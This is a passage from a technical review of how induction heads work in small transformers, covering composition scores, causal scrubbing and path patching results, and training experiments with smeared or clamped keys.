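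where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the second-layer head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the first-layer head. What it computed was either

$$\lVert W_K W_O W_V W_Q^\top\rVert_F \quad\text{or}\quad \lVert W_V W_Q^\top W_K W_O\rVert_F .$$

In the rank-one example, the correct numerator is $ab\,|k\cdot w|$, while both reordered versions equal $ab\,|k\cdot w|\,|r\cdot q|$. The extra factor $|r\cdot q|$ compares the direction the earlier head reads with the direction the later head uses for its queries. In an induction head the two directions should agree, because the previous-token head reads a token's identity and the induction head's query expresses the current token's identity in the same form. For most other kinds of composition, there is no reason to expect agreement.

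The hand-built heads show how much composition the faulty score can miss. When the later head reads its queries from dimensions 0 to 3, the correct and faulty scores are both 0.5. When it reads its queries from dimensions 4 to 7, its keys still read everything the earlier head writes, and the correct score stays at 0.5, but the faulty score drops to zero. The original figure therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other composition, which made the model look simpler than it was.

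The bug also affects the reply about circularity. In the rank-one case, the faulty numerator equals the absolute value of the matching eigenvalue, so the original figure was already biased towards pairs with eigenvalues of large magnitude. But it was not biased towards positive eigenvalues, so the argument based on their sign still holds.

In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also compose with a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original description was therefore wrong to attribute all the significant composition to a single first-layer head, but its main conclusion about the keys still holds. Olah notes that the extra composition is consistent with induction heads using more than the minimal mechanism. A head that attends to several recent tokens could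 help induction heads match longer stretches of text, but composition scores can't show whether these two use it that way.

Even with the right norm, the score can mislead about which heads work together. It gives most weight to the strongest directions. Suppose the earlier head writes two directions with strengths 3 and 1, and the later head reads two with the same strengths. If they share only their strongest direction, the score is 9/10 = 0.9. If they share only their weakest, it is 1/10 = 0.1, even though one direction overlaps perfectly in both cases. The score is also calculated as if all directions in the residual stream were equally common inputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real activations lie more along some directions than others, so a model might hardly use an overlap that looks large in the weights.

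Another difficulty is that different weights can carry out the same computation. Suppose that $w$ and $k$ both point along $(1,1)$, which gives a rank-one K score of 1. If we triple the first coordinate of everything written to the stream and divide it by three wherever a head reads it, the model behaves as before, ignoring layer normalisation, because the dot product of $(3,1)$ and $(1/3,1)$ is still 2. But the cosine between these vectors is 0.6, so the score falls to 0.6.

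Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on a public two-layer attention-only model, using the two strongest previous-token heads in the first layer and the two strongest induction heads in the second. They compared the composition score with their own measure, the projection kernel. This is the sum of the squared cosines between the subspace that one head writes to and the subspace that another reads from, regardless of the strengths. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the projection kernel equals 1 in both cases.

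The projection kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking one of the two previous-token heads to the top induction head. The K-composition score was large for one of these pairs but small for the other, and it was relatively high for many pairs with no known role in induction. Someone who relied on the composition score alone could easily have missed one of the previous-token heads. However, this comparison relies on the heads' attention behaviour, and no patching experiment confirmed that the top induction head uses both previous-token heads.

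### Ablating V-composition

Elhage and colleagues had found no significant V-composition between any two heads. But 12 heads in each layer can form 144 virtual attention heads, and many small contributions might add up. They therefore measured the combined effect of all these paths on the loss, without having to compute each path separately:

1. They run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
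2. They run it again with those patterns fixed. Each head computes and saves its output, but adds zero to the stream. The logits now come only from the direct path, which runs from the token embedding straight to the unembedding.
3. They run it a third time with the same fixed patterns, and each head adds the output that it saved in step 2. Those outputs came from heads that read only token embeddings, so this run includes the direct path and the individual heads but no virtual heads.
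4. In the next run, each head adds the output that it saved in step 3. The second-layer heads had by then read the first layer's output through their values, so this run includes the virtual heads.

The marginal effect of V-composition is the difference in loss between the last two runs. This effect was fairly small, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that the direct path and the individual heads deserve more attention. When they divided the individual heads by layer, those in the second layer, where the induction heads are, seemed to matter more.

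The ablation can't show whether Q- or K-composition matters, because the fixed attention patterns come from the complete model. In step 2, the previous-token head adds nothing to the stream, but the induction head still attends to [B] because its pattern already reflects the previous-token signal from step 1. Any benefit from K-composition is therefore credited to an individual second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues say that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition, and later causal tests intervened on the induction head's inputs.

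They also suggest that gradient-based attribution, which estimates importance from the effect of very small changes, could miss K-composition. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on [B], a tiny change in the key hardly alters the attention weight. The token before [B] then looks unimportant, even though the head depends on it to find [B].

### A replication with idealised attention

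Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. To test how well a simple rule describes each head, they replaced its attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head. For example, if removing a head raised the loss by 0.10 and using the idealised scores raised it by 0.035, the rule would recover 65% of the loss difference.

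For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99% of the head's effect. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact [A][B]...[A] matches recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches, where [A][B][C]...[A][B] leads to [C], recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so came from attention that neither rule captures. This suggests that the minimal account describes the previous-token head almost completely but simplifies the induction head a good deal.

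These percentages measure how well the rules describe where the heads attend. They don't identify the route, because an idealised pattern has the same effect whether the original head computed its attention through keys or queries. To find the route, Scherlis's group examined the weights, as Elhage and colleagues had. They found that K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head's OV matrix copied token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped this information back to the usual token embedding, where it could match the current token.

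## Testing the key, query and value claims in a two-layer model

In two-layer models, the weights point to K-composition as the main link between the previous-token head and the induction head, but they can't show how much of the induction head's usefulness depends on that link. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to measure this in two studies by feeding the head's keys, queries and values information from different texts. The studies used different measures. The standard account explained 35% of the induction heads' effect in the first study and 28% in the second, and the claim about the queries did worst in both.

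### The model and its heads

Both studies appear to use the same model, an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads, trained on web pages. Researchers refer to its heads by layer and number, counting from zero. Head 0.0 is the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads. The researchers identified them from attention patterns on short texts, including one that repeats the name "Dursley". Hugging Face hosts the weights as ArthurConmy's *redwood_attn_2l*.

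This model, like those that Elhage and colleagues built, leaves position embeddings out of the values. That rules out the usual form of pointer arithmetic but not other kinds of Q-composition.

The studies test three claims of the standard account: the induction heads' values come straight from the token embeddings, their queries do too, and their keys come from the previous-token head.

### Keeping only the claimed inputs

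Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a general way to test explanations like this one. Any explanation of a model implies that some changes inside the model should not affect its performance. In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes as many of these changes as possible at once and checks whether the model still performs as well.

Suppose the explanation is that a unit checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3. The unit's activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should then be interchangeable, since both inputs pass the check. If the explanation gives a unit no role, we can replace its activation with one from any other input. The induction experiments rely almost entirely on this second kind of replacement.

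The replacement always comes from a real text, because setting an activation to zero or to its average tests a different claim. Later layers may depend on a head's output having a normal size and spread, even if the head carries no information that helps with induction. Zeroing the output would then hurt the model, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the head's information mattered.

The team evaluated the model's predictions only after tokens for which induction tends to help. To find these tokens, it compared two simple predictors on a large collection of text. The first used only how often token B follows token A in general. The second also used the text so far: if B had followed A $m$ times and something else had followed it $n$ times, the predictor added $\beta m$ to the logit of B and $\beta n$ to the logit of "not B", for a fixed constant $\beta$. The team kept every A for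 which the second predictor had a clearly lower average loss. It didn't check whether induction gave the right answer in each case, because it also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction.

On these tokens the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When both induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose to 0.213. Each experiment then restored some of the inputs and measured the loss $L$ again. The share of the loss recovered is

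$$\frac{0.213-L}{0.213-0.160}.$$

Each text had one fixed partner text, which supplied all the scrambled activations. To test the value claim, the team computed the induction heads' values from the original token embeddings and the partner's first-layer outputs. This recovered 90% of the loss. The same test on the queries recovered only 51%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.186.

The test of the keys was stricter. The keys kept only what head 0.0 carried from the previous token. The direct embeddings, the outputs of the other first-layer heads, and anything head 0.0 carried from other positions came from the partner text. Head 0.0's attention weights did too, so the head could not adapt its attention to the original text. These keys still recovered 79%.

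Applying all these restrictions together recovered 35%. The team described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote the induction heads paper and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently didn't expect the minimal account to be complete.

### What the account was missing

The team then let more information through, one step at a time. Each of the first three number columns in the table shows the loss recovered when only that column's input is restricted.

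| Information kept | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| The same token, also through the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left fully intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads treated as if they read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
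| Exceptions in head 0.0's attention added | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Most first-layer heads give some attention to the current token, so their output usually contains a transformed version of it, which an induction head can learn to use alongside the original embedding. In the first refinement, the team therefore let the current token reach the queries and values through every first-layer head, and let the previous token reach the keys in the same way. The first layer's attention weights still came from the partner text, so an induction head couldn't benefit from how first-layer attention varied with context.

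Next, the team allowed the queries and keys to use three consecutive tokens. An induction head might respond more strongly to a two-token match than to a one-token match. The key could also depend on [B], so that the head copies some tokens more readily than others. The team tried different sets of positions and found that the queries and keys each needed at least three tokens to capture nearly all of the benefit.

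The third refinement concerned heads 0.2 and 0.5 and, to a lesser extent, 0.1. These heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. In one text, for example, head 0.2 attended from the last " Democratic" to all the earlier ones. A first-layer head's values carry only token embeddings, so attending to copies of a word has the same effect as attending to the word itself.

The earlier experiments handled these heads badly because they took the attention weights from the partner text, where copies usually occur in other places. The current token might therefore receive a weight of 0.3, for example, instead of nearly all the attention. When the team stopped scrambling these three heads and head 0.0 in the queries and keys, the total rose to 91%.

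However, leaving four heads intact explains little about what they contribute. In the fourth refinement, the team made the claim more precise by splitting the output of each of the three copy-attending heads into two parts. The first was what the output would have been if the head had attended only to the current token, and the second was the remainder. In the queries, the team kept the first part and took the remainder from the partner text. The queries still recovered 97%. Returning the keys to the three-token version lowered the total to 86%, but this version explains much more about the mechanism.

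Finally, the team examined when head 0.0 attends to something other than the previous token. For instance, the tokeniser splits some apostrophes into two tokens, and in "I've" the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it often attends two tokens back. The team used a few such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and took head 0.0's attention weights only from positions of the same type. This was the only induction experiment to rely on activations being interchangeable because they share a property. Sorting the positions raised the total to 89%, although the team acknowledged that two types were clearly too few.

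In every row of the table, the figure for all the restrictions together is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate figures. For the standard account, the product is $0.51\times0.79\times0.90\approx0.36$, and the measured figure is 35%. This low total could therefore reflect three separate losses that compound, with no special interaction between the keys and the queries.

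### Does this count as query composition?

The induction heads depend heavily on Q-composition by its formal definition, which is consistent with the poor result for the queries. Their queries use information written by first-layer heads, but most of that information is about the token already at the current position.

If a first-layer head attends only to the current token, it adds $W_{OV}^h W_E t_i$ to the stream. Adding up these heads and ignoring layer normalisation, the input to the query is

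$$\Big(I+\sum_h W_{OV}^h\Big)W_E\,t_i .$$

This depends only on $t_i$, so a separate embedding matrix for the queries could have the same effect. The first-layer heads have changed how the model represents the current token, but they haven't given the induction head any new information about the text.

Scrambling such a signal can still greatly disrupt the head's attention. In the earlier example, a match added 4 to the attention score and [B] received 0.92 of the attention. Suppose the original embedding supplies 2 of those points and first-layer copies of the same token supply the other 2. If the copies come from another text, the match adds only 2, and attention to [B] drops to about 0.60. The effect may be worse in practice, because the query now also contains an unrelated token and can draw attention to whatever followed that token.

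Head 0.2 attends like a duplicate-token head, the kind that pointer arithmetic relies on, and the induction heads use its output in their queries. But in this model it can't copy position embeddings, and the fourth refinement shows that nearly everything useful it adds to the query is a function of the current token. This is a reason for caution about patching results in other models, because an experimenter who knew only the head's attention pattern and its use in queries might conclude that it was supplying a pointer.

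With the three-token window, an earlier token can influence the query only if a first-layer head brings it to the current position, which is Q-composition in the fuller sense. Allowing this wider window raised the figure for the queries from 76% to 87%. The size of the increase partly depends on the order in which the team made its changes, so it only roughly measures how much the heads use longer matches. The increase fits the corrected composition figure for Elhage and colleagues' model, where two induction heads also composed with a head that attends to several recent tokens.

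This is consistent with the finding that K-composition is the dominant form of composition in the weights. The K-composition score does not depend on the input to the query, so it would be the same whether the query came directly from the embedding or from first-layer heads that had copied the current token.

### Testing individual paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied the same question with their general version of path patching. They treat paths from input to output as mediators, a term from causal statistics for the intermediate steps through which a cause produces its effect. A hypothesis is a list of paths that supposedly carry the whole effect of the text on the model's output. If the list is right, sending a second text along all the other paths should leave the output unchanged.

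This is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Each test needs only two texts and no claims about which activations are interchangeable.

The researchers measured the change in loss at each token. Let $L(x)$ be the intact model's loss at some token of text $x$, and $L_P(x,x')$ the loss when only the paths in the set $P$ receive $x$ and the others receive $x'$. The average unexplained effect is

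$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert L(x)-L_P(x,x')\rvert ,$$

and the proportion explained is one minus this quantity divided by its value for a baseline hypothesis. In the induction experiments, the baseline is that no path through heads 1.5 and 1.6 matters, while all other paths do. The paper gives the mean absolute change in loss under this baseline as 0.702 per token. A score of 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than this, and 100% means that the loss at every token is the same as in the original model.

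The test data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts that the model hadn't seen in training. They included tokens where induction doesn't help, unlike the data used in the causal scrubbing experiments.

The initial hypotheses were similar to those in the first study. One direct path leads from [B] to the value and another from the second [A] to the query. The key can receive input along any path through head 0.0, including those from earlier tokens. If [B] is the 13th token, there are 13 paths to the key and 15 in total.

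| Paths kept | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial hypotheses | 64.1% | 48.7% | about 53% | 28.2% |
| Current or previous token through all first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Three-token window for queries and keys | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| The candidate token added to head 1.5's keys | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The queries again did worst at first, though only by a few points. Letting the current token also pass through the eight first-layer heads raised their score by 24 points, close to the 25-point gain in the causal scrubbing experiments. The values also improved a good deal. The keys hardly changed, probably because this refinement had two opposing effects. It let the token before [B] reach the key through all the first-layer heads, but removed the tokens further back that had still been available through head 0.0.

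Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this as a sign that those older tokens matter. Head 0.0 looks almost only at the previous token, but head 0.6 attends to several recent ones. The researchers therefore let the key use the three tokens before [B], and the query use the current token and the two before it. This allows a match on three tokens in a row. The score for the queries and keys together rose from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the overall score from 48.6% to 55.2%. Three tokens was again the shortest window that performed well.

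### When an induction head does something else

The hypothesis now included every path the researchers thought induction should use, but it still left much of the effect unexplained. To find out why, they looked at individual texts and marked each token where the patched model's loss, averaged over several replacement texts, was higher or lower than the original's.

One of the texts was an article about the musician Jon Batiste. The patched model was worse at predicting words such as "Newport", and the first token of "Batiste", when they had already appeared in the article. These words often reappeared after a word that had not preceded them earlier, so matching the previous token would not have helped.

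Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose that head 1.5 has a second function, which they call parroting. Whatever the current token is, the head attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to be repeated, such as names, and copies them. In another example, it repeatedly attended to "Brazil" and "UFC". Both functions contribute to the same attention score, so a token can receive a high score because it followed an earlier copy of the current token, because it is the kind of word that texts repeat, or both.

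For parroting, the key has to carry the identity of the candidate token itself. The researchers added the paths that bring this information to head 1.5's keys, both directly from the embedding and through the first layer. This raised the proportion explained by 18.3 points, to 73.5%. The direct path doesn't involve composition, so part of the shortfall in the initial hypotheses was unrelated to how the head performs induction.

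The researchers also checked the three-token hypothesis on two narrower sets of tokens. On tokens where induction helps, its average error was 0.219, compared with 0.907 for the baseline. On repeated tokens outside the 200 most common, its error was 0.777, compared with 1.444. The hypothesis therefore explains about 76% of the effect on the induction tokens and 46% on the repeats, which supports the idea that the head was doing something besides induction. On all tokens, the same comparison gave errors of 0.244 and 0.432, or about 44% explained. The paper reports 55.2% for the hypothesis elsewhere but seems to use a different baseline there, so the 76%, 46% and 44% figures are best compared only with each other.

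In the first study, head 1.5's parroting may also have produced some of the improvement that the causal scrubbing team attributed to longer matches. The team let the keys use the last three tokens, which included the candidate token itself.

### Why the two sets of percentages differ

In both studies, the value claim scored highest, followed by the key claim and then the query claim. The first study's scores were mostly higher. For example, the key claim scored 79% there and about 53% in the second study.

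Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took their induction subset from the causal scrubbing study. With the same hypothesis and measure, the proportion explained was about 76% on that subset and 44% on all tokens. The causal scrubbing study also reported lower percentages when it included every token.

The measures also differ in how they average errors. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so an improvement on one token can cancel a deterioration on another, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute change at each token before averaging. For example, if scrambling the induction heads raises the losses on two tokens by 0.6 and 0.2, the mean rise is 0.4. Suppose that testing a hypothesis raises the first loss by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.1. The average loss rises by 0.1, which causal scrubbing counts as 75% recovered.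 The average absolute change is 0.2, so the other measure counts 50% as explained.

Patching does sometimes lower the loss on a token. The Batiste article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk", as induction would suggest. The patched model is worse at induction and so has a lower loss on "Jazz". An average over tokens would count this as evidence for the hypothesis, even though the patched model no longer behaves like the original.

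Averaging first can sometimes be useful, though. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Its answers might partly reflect which animal's name is more common. If the data also include the same questions with "smaller", that preference helps on some questions and hurts on others, so averaging cancels it out and leaves the effect of the model's knowledge about animals. For induction heads, averaging could similarly cancel out habits that have no overall effect on the loss.

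The studies also made different claims about head 0.0. The causal scrubbing study allowed the head to contribute only the previous token and took its attention weights from another text. The path patching study initially allowed it to use any token up to [B], with its normal attention. This less restrictive claim should have favoured the path patching study, so the choice of tokens and the measure must have outweighed it.

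### Sufficient explanations can be incomplete

Both studies test whether a set of paths is sufficient by keeping those paths and scrambling the rest. A high score shows that the chosen paths can reproduce most of the behaviour by themselves, but other paths may also be able to.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three determine the result, so a hypothesis that mentions only three gets a perfect score. The hypothesis is still misleading about the model, because all five components contribute to the vote and removing one of the three would not change the result.

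The same could happen with a head that uses both routes to induction. An experiment that kept only the key route could recover almost the whole effect without revealing the query route. The two-layer model can't use pointer arithmetic, but its previous-token head and the heads that attend to several recent tokens could overlap in a similar way.

Automated searches can also miss redundant components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that works backwards from a model's output and removes each connection if doing so makes little difference. The public two-layer model has 305 connections when each head's queries, keys and values are counted separately. The program again found heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6 in this model, both when it replaced activations with those from other texts and when it set them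 to zero.

The program failed on a toy model where either of two heads was enough to produce the output. It removed the first head and discarded it because the output didn't change while the second was still there. Removing the second head then changed the output, so the program kept that one. The resulting circuit was sufficient but contained only half of the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues note that the toy case has easy fixes, though it is less clear which would help most in real language models.

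Detecting what a circuit has left out requires the opposite experiment, disabling the circuit and examining the rest of the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a statistical test for this. If the circuit performs all the relevant computation, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the original model's performance. Any dependence means that the rest of the model still contains something relevant. The paper uses separate tests for whether the circuit performs as well as the full model and whether it contains unnecessary connections.

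A high score can be misleading for other reasons. Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so an explanation based on the wrong one may still pass. The method may also miss components that work against the behaviour. If a model has one circuit that copies a token and another that sometimes suppresses the copying, an explanation that omits the suppression can seem to recover more of the performance than it should.

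A low score at least shows that something among the scrambled inputs matters, as when keeping only the direct path to the query recovers half of the loss. But it doesn't show whether the standard account is nearly right or seriously wrong. In a later comment on the causal scrubbing post, a co-author regretted having been too confident about what such numbers meant. A result of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the actual results seemed to call for some measure of partial correctness. The co-author suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

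The same author argued elsewhere that the results showed induction heads aren't the simple circuit many people had claimed. This seems a fair description of everything heads 1.5 and 1.6 do, but it is less convincing as an objection to K-composition, since the largest gap was in the queries and mostly involved extra copies of the current token. The strict key test recovered 79% using only the previous token, which a single head supplied.

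Neither study reports the most direct test of whether the heads need K-composition, which would be to scramble only head 0.0's contribution to the induction heads' keys and leave every other input intact. The 79% result shows that this contribution performs most of the keys' function on the selected tokens, but not how much of the induction would survive without it.

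## Changing the keys during training

If the main thing an induction head lacks is a key that carries the previous token, a model with such keys built in should be able to learn induction without a previous-token head. Researchers have tested this by changing how models compute their keys and training them from scratch.

### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues gave each attention head one extra trainable number, $\alpha$, which mixes the key at each position with the key from the position before:

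$$\tilde k_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha$ into a share between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same, and so do all the queries and values. They call this a "smeared key". Writing $s$ for $\sigma(\alpha)$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$q_i\cdot\tilde k_j = s\,(q_i\cdot k_j)+(1-s)\,(q_i\cdot k_{j-1}).$$

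When $s$ is 0, the head compares the current token with the token before each candidate, which normally takes two layers. In C A B D E A, position 3 has the key of A but still has the value of B, so the final A matches that key and the head copies B. The proof that a small one-layer model can't do this no longer applies, because it assumes each key depends only on its own token and position.

Smearing keys is cruder than using a previous-token head. A previous-token head can write to a separate part of the stream, so that the induction head reads the previous token and ignores the current one, whereas a smeared head applies the same weights to both. If a full match adds 4 to the score and $s$ is 0.2, B scores 3.2, but each A scores 0.8 because its key still partly expresses its own token. Attention to B is then about 0.77, compared with 0.92 when $s$ is 0. The head can compensate by doubling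 the query's length, which raises attention to B to 0.98.

Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, alongside ordinary models of the same size. Each had 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on about 10 billion tokens. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. In ordinary small models with two or more layers, this gap widens abruptly after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens of training, as induction heads form. Ordinary one-layer models don't show this jump.

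The researchers reasoned that if induction heads are the main cause of the jump, smeared keys should produce it in one-layer models and might make it happen earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the jump, and the two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. The paper's main text reports the earlier timing for "two-layer and larger models", but its description of the models lists only one-layer and two-layer models.

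### What a ready-made key can show

The one-layer result is good evidence that a shifted key is enough. No head in that model can pass its output to another, so the improvement can't have come from composition. The two-layer result is harder to interpret because a previous-token head could still form there. The earlier jump shows only that one didn't have to form first.

Neither result shows that ordinary models use only the key route, since the models in this experiment couldn't use pointer arithmetic. The opposite experiment would give each query the position just after the earlier copy of the current token. A one-layer model would probably learn induction from that too, which would show that a pointer is also enough. Olsson and colleagues rate the smeared-key experiment as medium-strength evidence about small models and weak evidence about large ones, where the mechanism might differ or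 change during training.

Smearing also gives every head access to the previous token, not just induction heads, so some of the benefit could come from other uses of neighbouring tokens. Later work on similar changes suggests that these uses matter, at least in large models.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, let heads mix the values as well as the keys:

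$$\hat k_j=\alpha_1k_j+\alpha_2k_{j-1},\qquad \hat v_j=\beta_1v_j+\beta_2v_{j-1}.$$

A one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly on random sequences in which every repeated token had the same successor as before, and it learned much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. An ordinary one-layer model did poorly, and an ordinary four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

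They also trained a 2.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and looked at the mixtures it learned. The model has 128 sets of keys and values, each shared by several heads. An induction head needs a key that comes mostly from the previous token and a value that comes mostly from the current one.

| | Key mostly from current token | Key mostly from previous token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value mostly from current token | 50 | 17 |
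| Value mostly from previous token | 9 | 52 |

Only 17 of the 128 sets have the induction arrangement. Xu and colleagues drew the initial mixtures at random, which would put about 32 sets in each cell, so training made this arrangement rarer than chance. The model may still perform a lot of induction, since a few heads may be enough and ordinary previous-token heads can still form in a model this deep. But the modified model's better benchmark results, an average of 38.6 compared with 36.5, are weak evidence about induction in particular.

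*Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduces Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. On a recall task with sequences of length 500, a one-layer transformer needed a width of 128, while a width of 16 was enough with either a second layer or Canon layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a follow-up with models of up to 8 billion parameters, uses induction to illustrate what a Canon layer can do early in the network, but reports that most of the gain comes from later layers.

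### Clamping activations while a model learns

A smeared key changes the architecture, and the model learns how much to shift. A more controlled approach is to fix a chosen activation at its ideal value throughout training while the rest of the model learns. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call this clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* and compare it to optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to switch selected neurons on and off with light.

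The models had two attention-only layers with eight heads each, a 64-dimensional stream and rotary position embeddings. Each input showed two handwritten characters with a label after each, then repeated one of the characters. Given A 0 B 1 A, the model should answer 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model couldn't memorise them. It first learned to guess between the two labels present, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

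The researchers clamped activations because copying weights between models proved unsuitable. When they gave a new model the trained first layer of another model, the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. Models that start from different weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so a second layer can be slow to learn to read the output of a first layer that works well.

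One experiment supplied the whole contribution of a previous-token head by running each sequence twice. In the first run, the second layer received A A 0 B A instead of A 0 B 1 A, so each key after the first came from the preceding token while the final query still came from A. The second run reused the resulting attention patterns but took its values from the original sequence. This is close to a smeared key with $s$ fixed at 0. It also makes the task slightly easier, because the current and previous tokens no longer share a stream.

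For these experiments they kept only one second-layer head, which learned the task by itself.

| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
| --- | --- |
| None | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| A previous-token attention pattern in one first-layer head | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | A plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
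| Copying the attended label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The induction head's finished attention pattern | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Almost smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts must develop together: a first layer that fetches the previous token, a match between queries and keys, and a copying circuit. They illustrate the delay with a toy model that has to learn three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ from their product:

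$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2 .$$

The stars mark the correct values. The gradient for $a$ contains the factor $b_jc_k$, so $a$ barely changes while $b$ and $c$ are small, and the same is true of $b$ and $c$. Fixing $c$ at its correct value shortens the plateau, and fixing both $b$ and $c$ removes it. This plausibly explains the earlier jump in the two-layer smeared-key model, which had one fewer part to learn.

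The table also shows that even with shifted keys, the model still has to learn to match and copy. Which of these takes longer to learn depends on the data. Adding characters slowed learning of the matching circuit but not the copying circuit, and adding labels did the reverse.

Clamping all eight first-layer heads to a previous-token attention pattern severely slowed learning. The researchers suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying by contributing to the induction heads' values.

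### Several previous-token heads feed several induction heads

In the finished model, three first-layer heads (1, 2 and 5) attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads performed induction. Singh and colleagues first removed the previous-token heads one at a time while keeping a single second-layer head active. Only head 2 seemed to matter much. They then did the reverse and kept just one head in each layer, with the second layer's values held at their normal state. This revealed six working connections:

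- head 1 to induction head 3
- head 2 to induction heads 1, 2 and 3
- head 5 to induction heads 1 and 3

The strongest connection, from head 2 to induction head 3, reached 90% accuracy by itself. The earlier test missed most of these connections because the other previous-token heads could take over when one was removed. The induction heads were also redundant. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and keeping only that head still gave 98%.

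In another set of ablations, the researchers separated attention from copying by removing a group of first-layer heads while preserving either the second layer's attention patterns or its values.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

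The previous-token heads thus mainly affect where the induction heads attend. The other five mainly supply the induction heads' values, so this model has much more V-composition than Elhage and colleagues found in their language model. These figures alone don't separate K-composition from Q-composition, because preserving the values still lets both queries and keys change. Composition scores did pick out the strongest links through keys and values, but Singh and colleagues found the scores much noisier overall than the ablations.

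### When the keys change their content

Much the same group later studied a model that learned induction and then abandoned it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task but kept each character's label the same throughout training, so the model could either read the answer from the examples, as before, or memorise the labels. The model first used induction. Later it recalled the queried character's label from training and searched for that label in the sequence, regardless of which character came before it.

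The second layer barely changed during this switch. Putting its final weights into earlier versions of the model left their behavior unchanged, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. A label's key had carried information about the character before it, but after the switch it seemed to carry information about the label itself.

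At the end of training, the researchers removed the first layer's outputs from one kind of second-layer input at a time. On sequences that required memorised labels, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when they removed these outputs from the keys, 59.3% for the values and 95.4% for the queries. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%. The heads still relied heavily on K-composition, although the model no longer favoured induction. Establishing the standard mechanism therefore requires showing that a head's keys carry the previous token, not only that they depend on an earlier layer.

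Singh and colleagues then trained a new model on a task that only induction could solve. It made little progress from scratch, but learned quickly when they fixed its second layer and unembedding at the earlier model's final weights. This complements the 2024 experiment, where a ready-made first layer sped up learning in the second. It suggests that the same second-layer head can support either strategy, depending on what the first layer puts in the head's keys.

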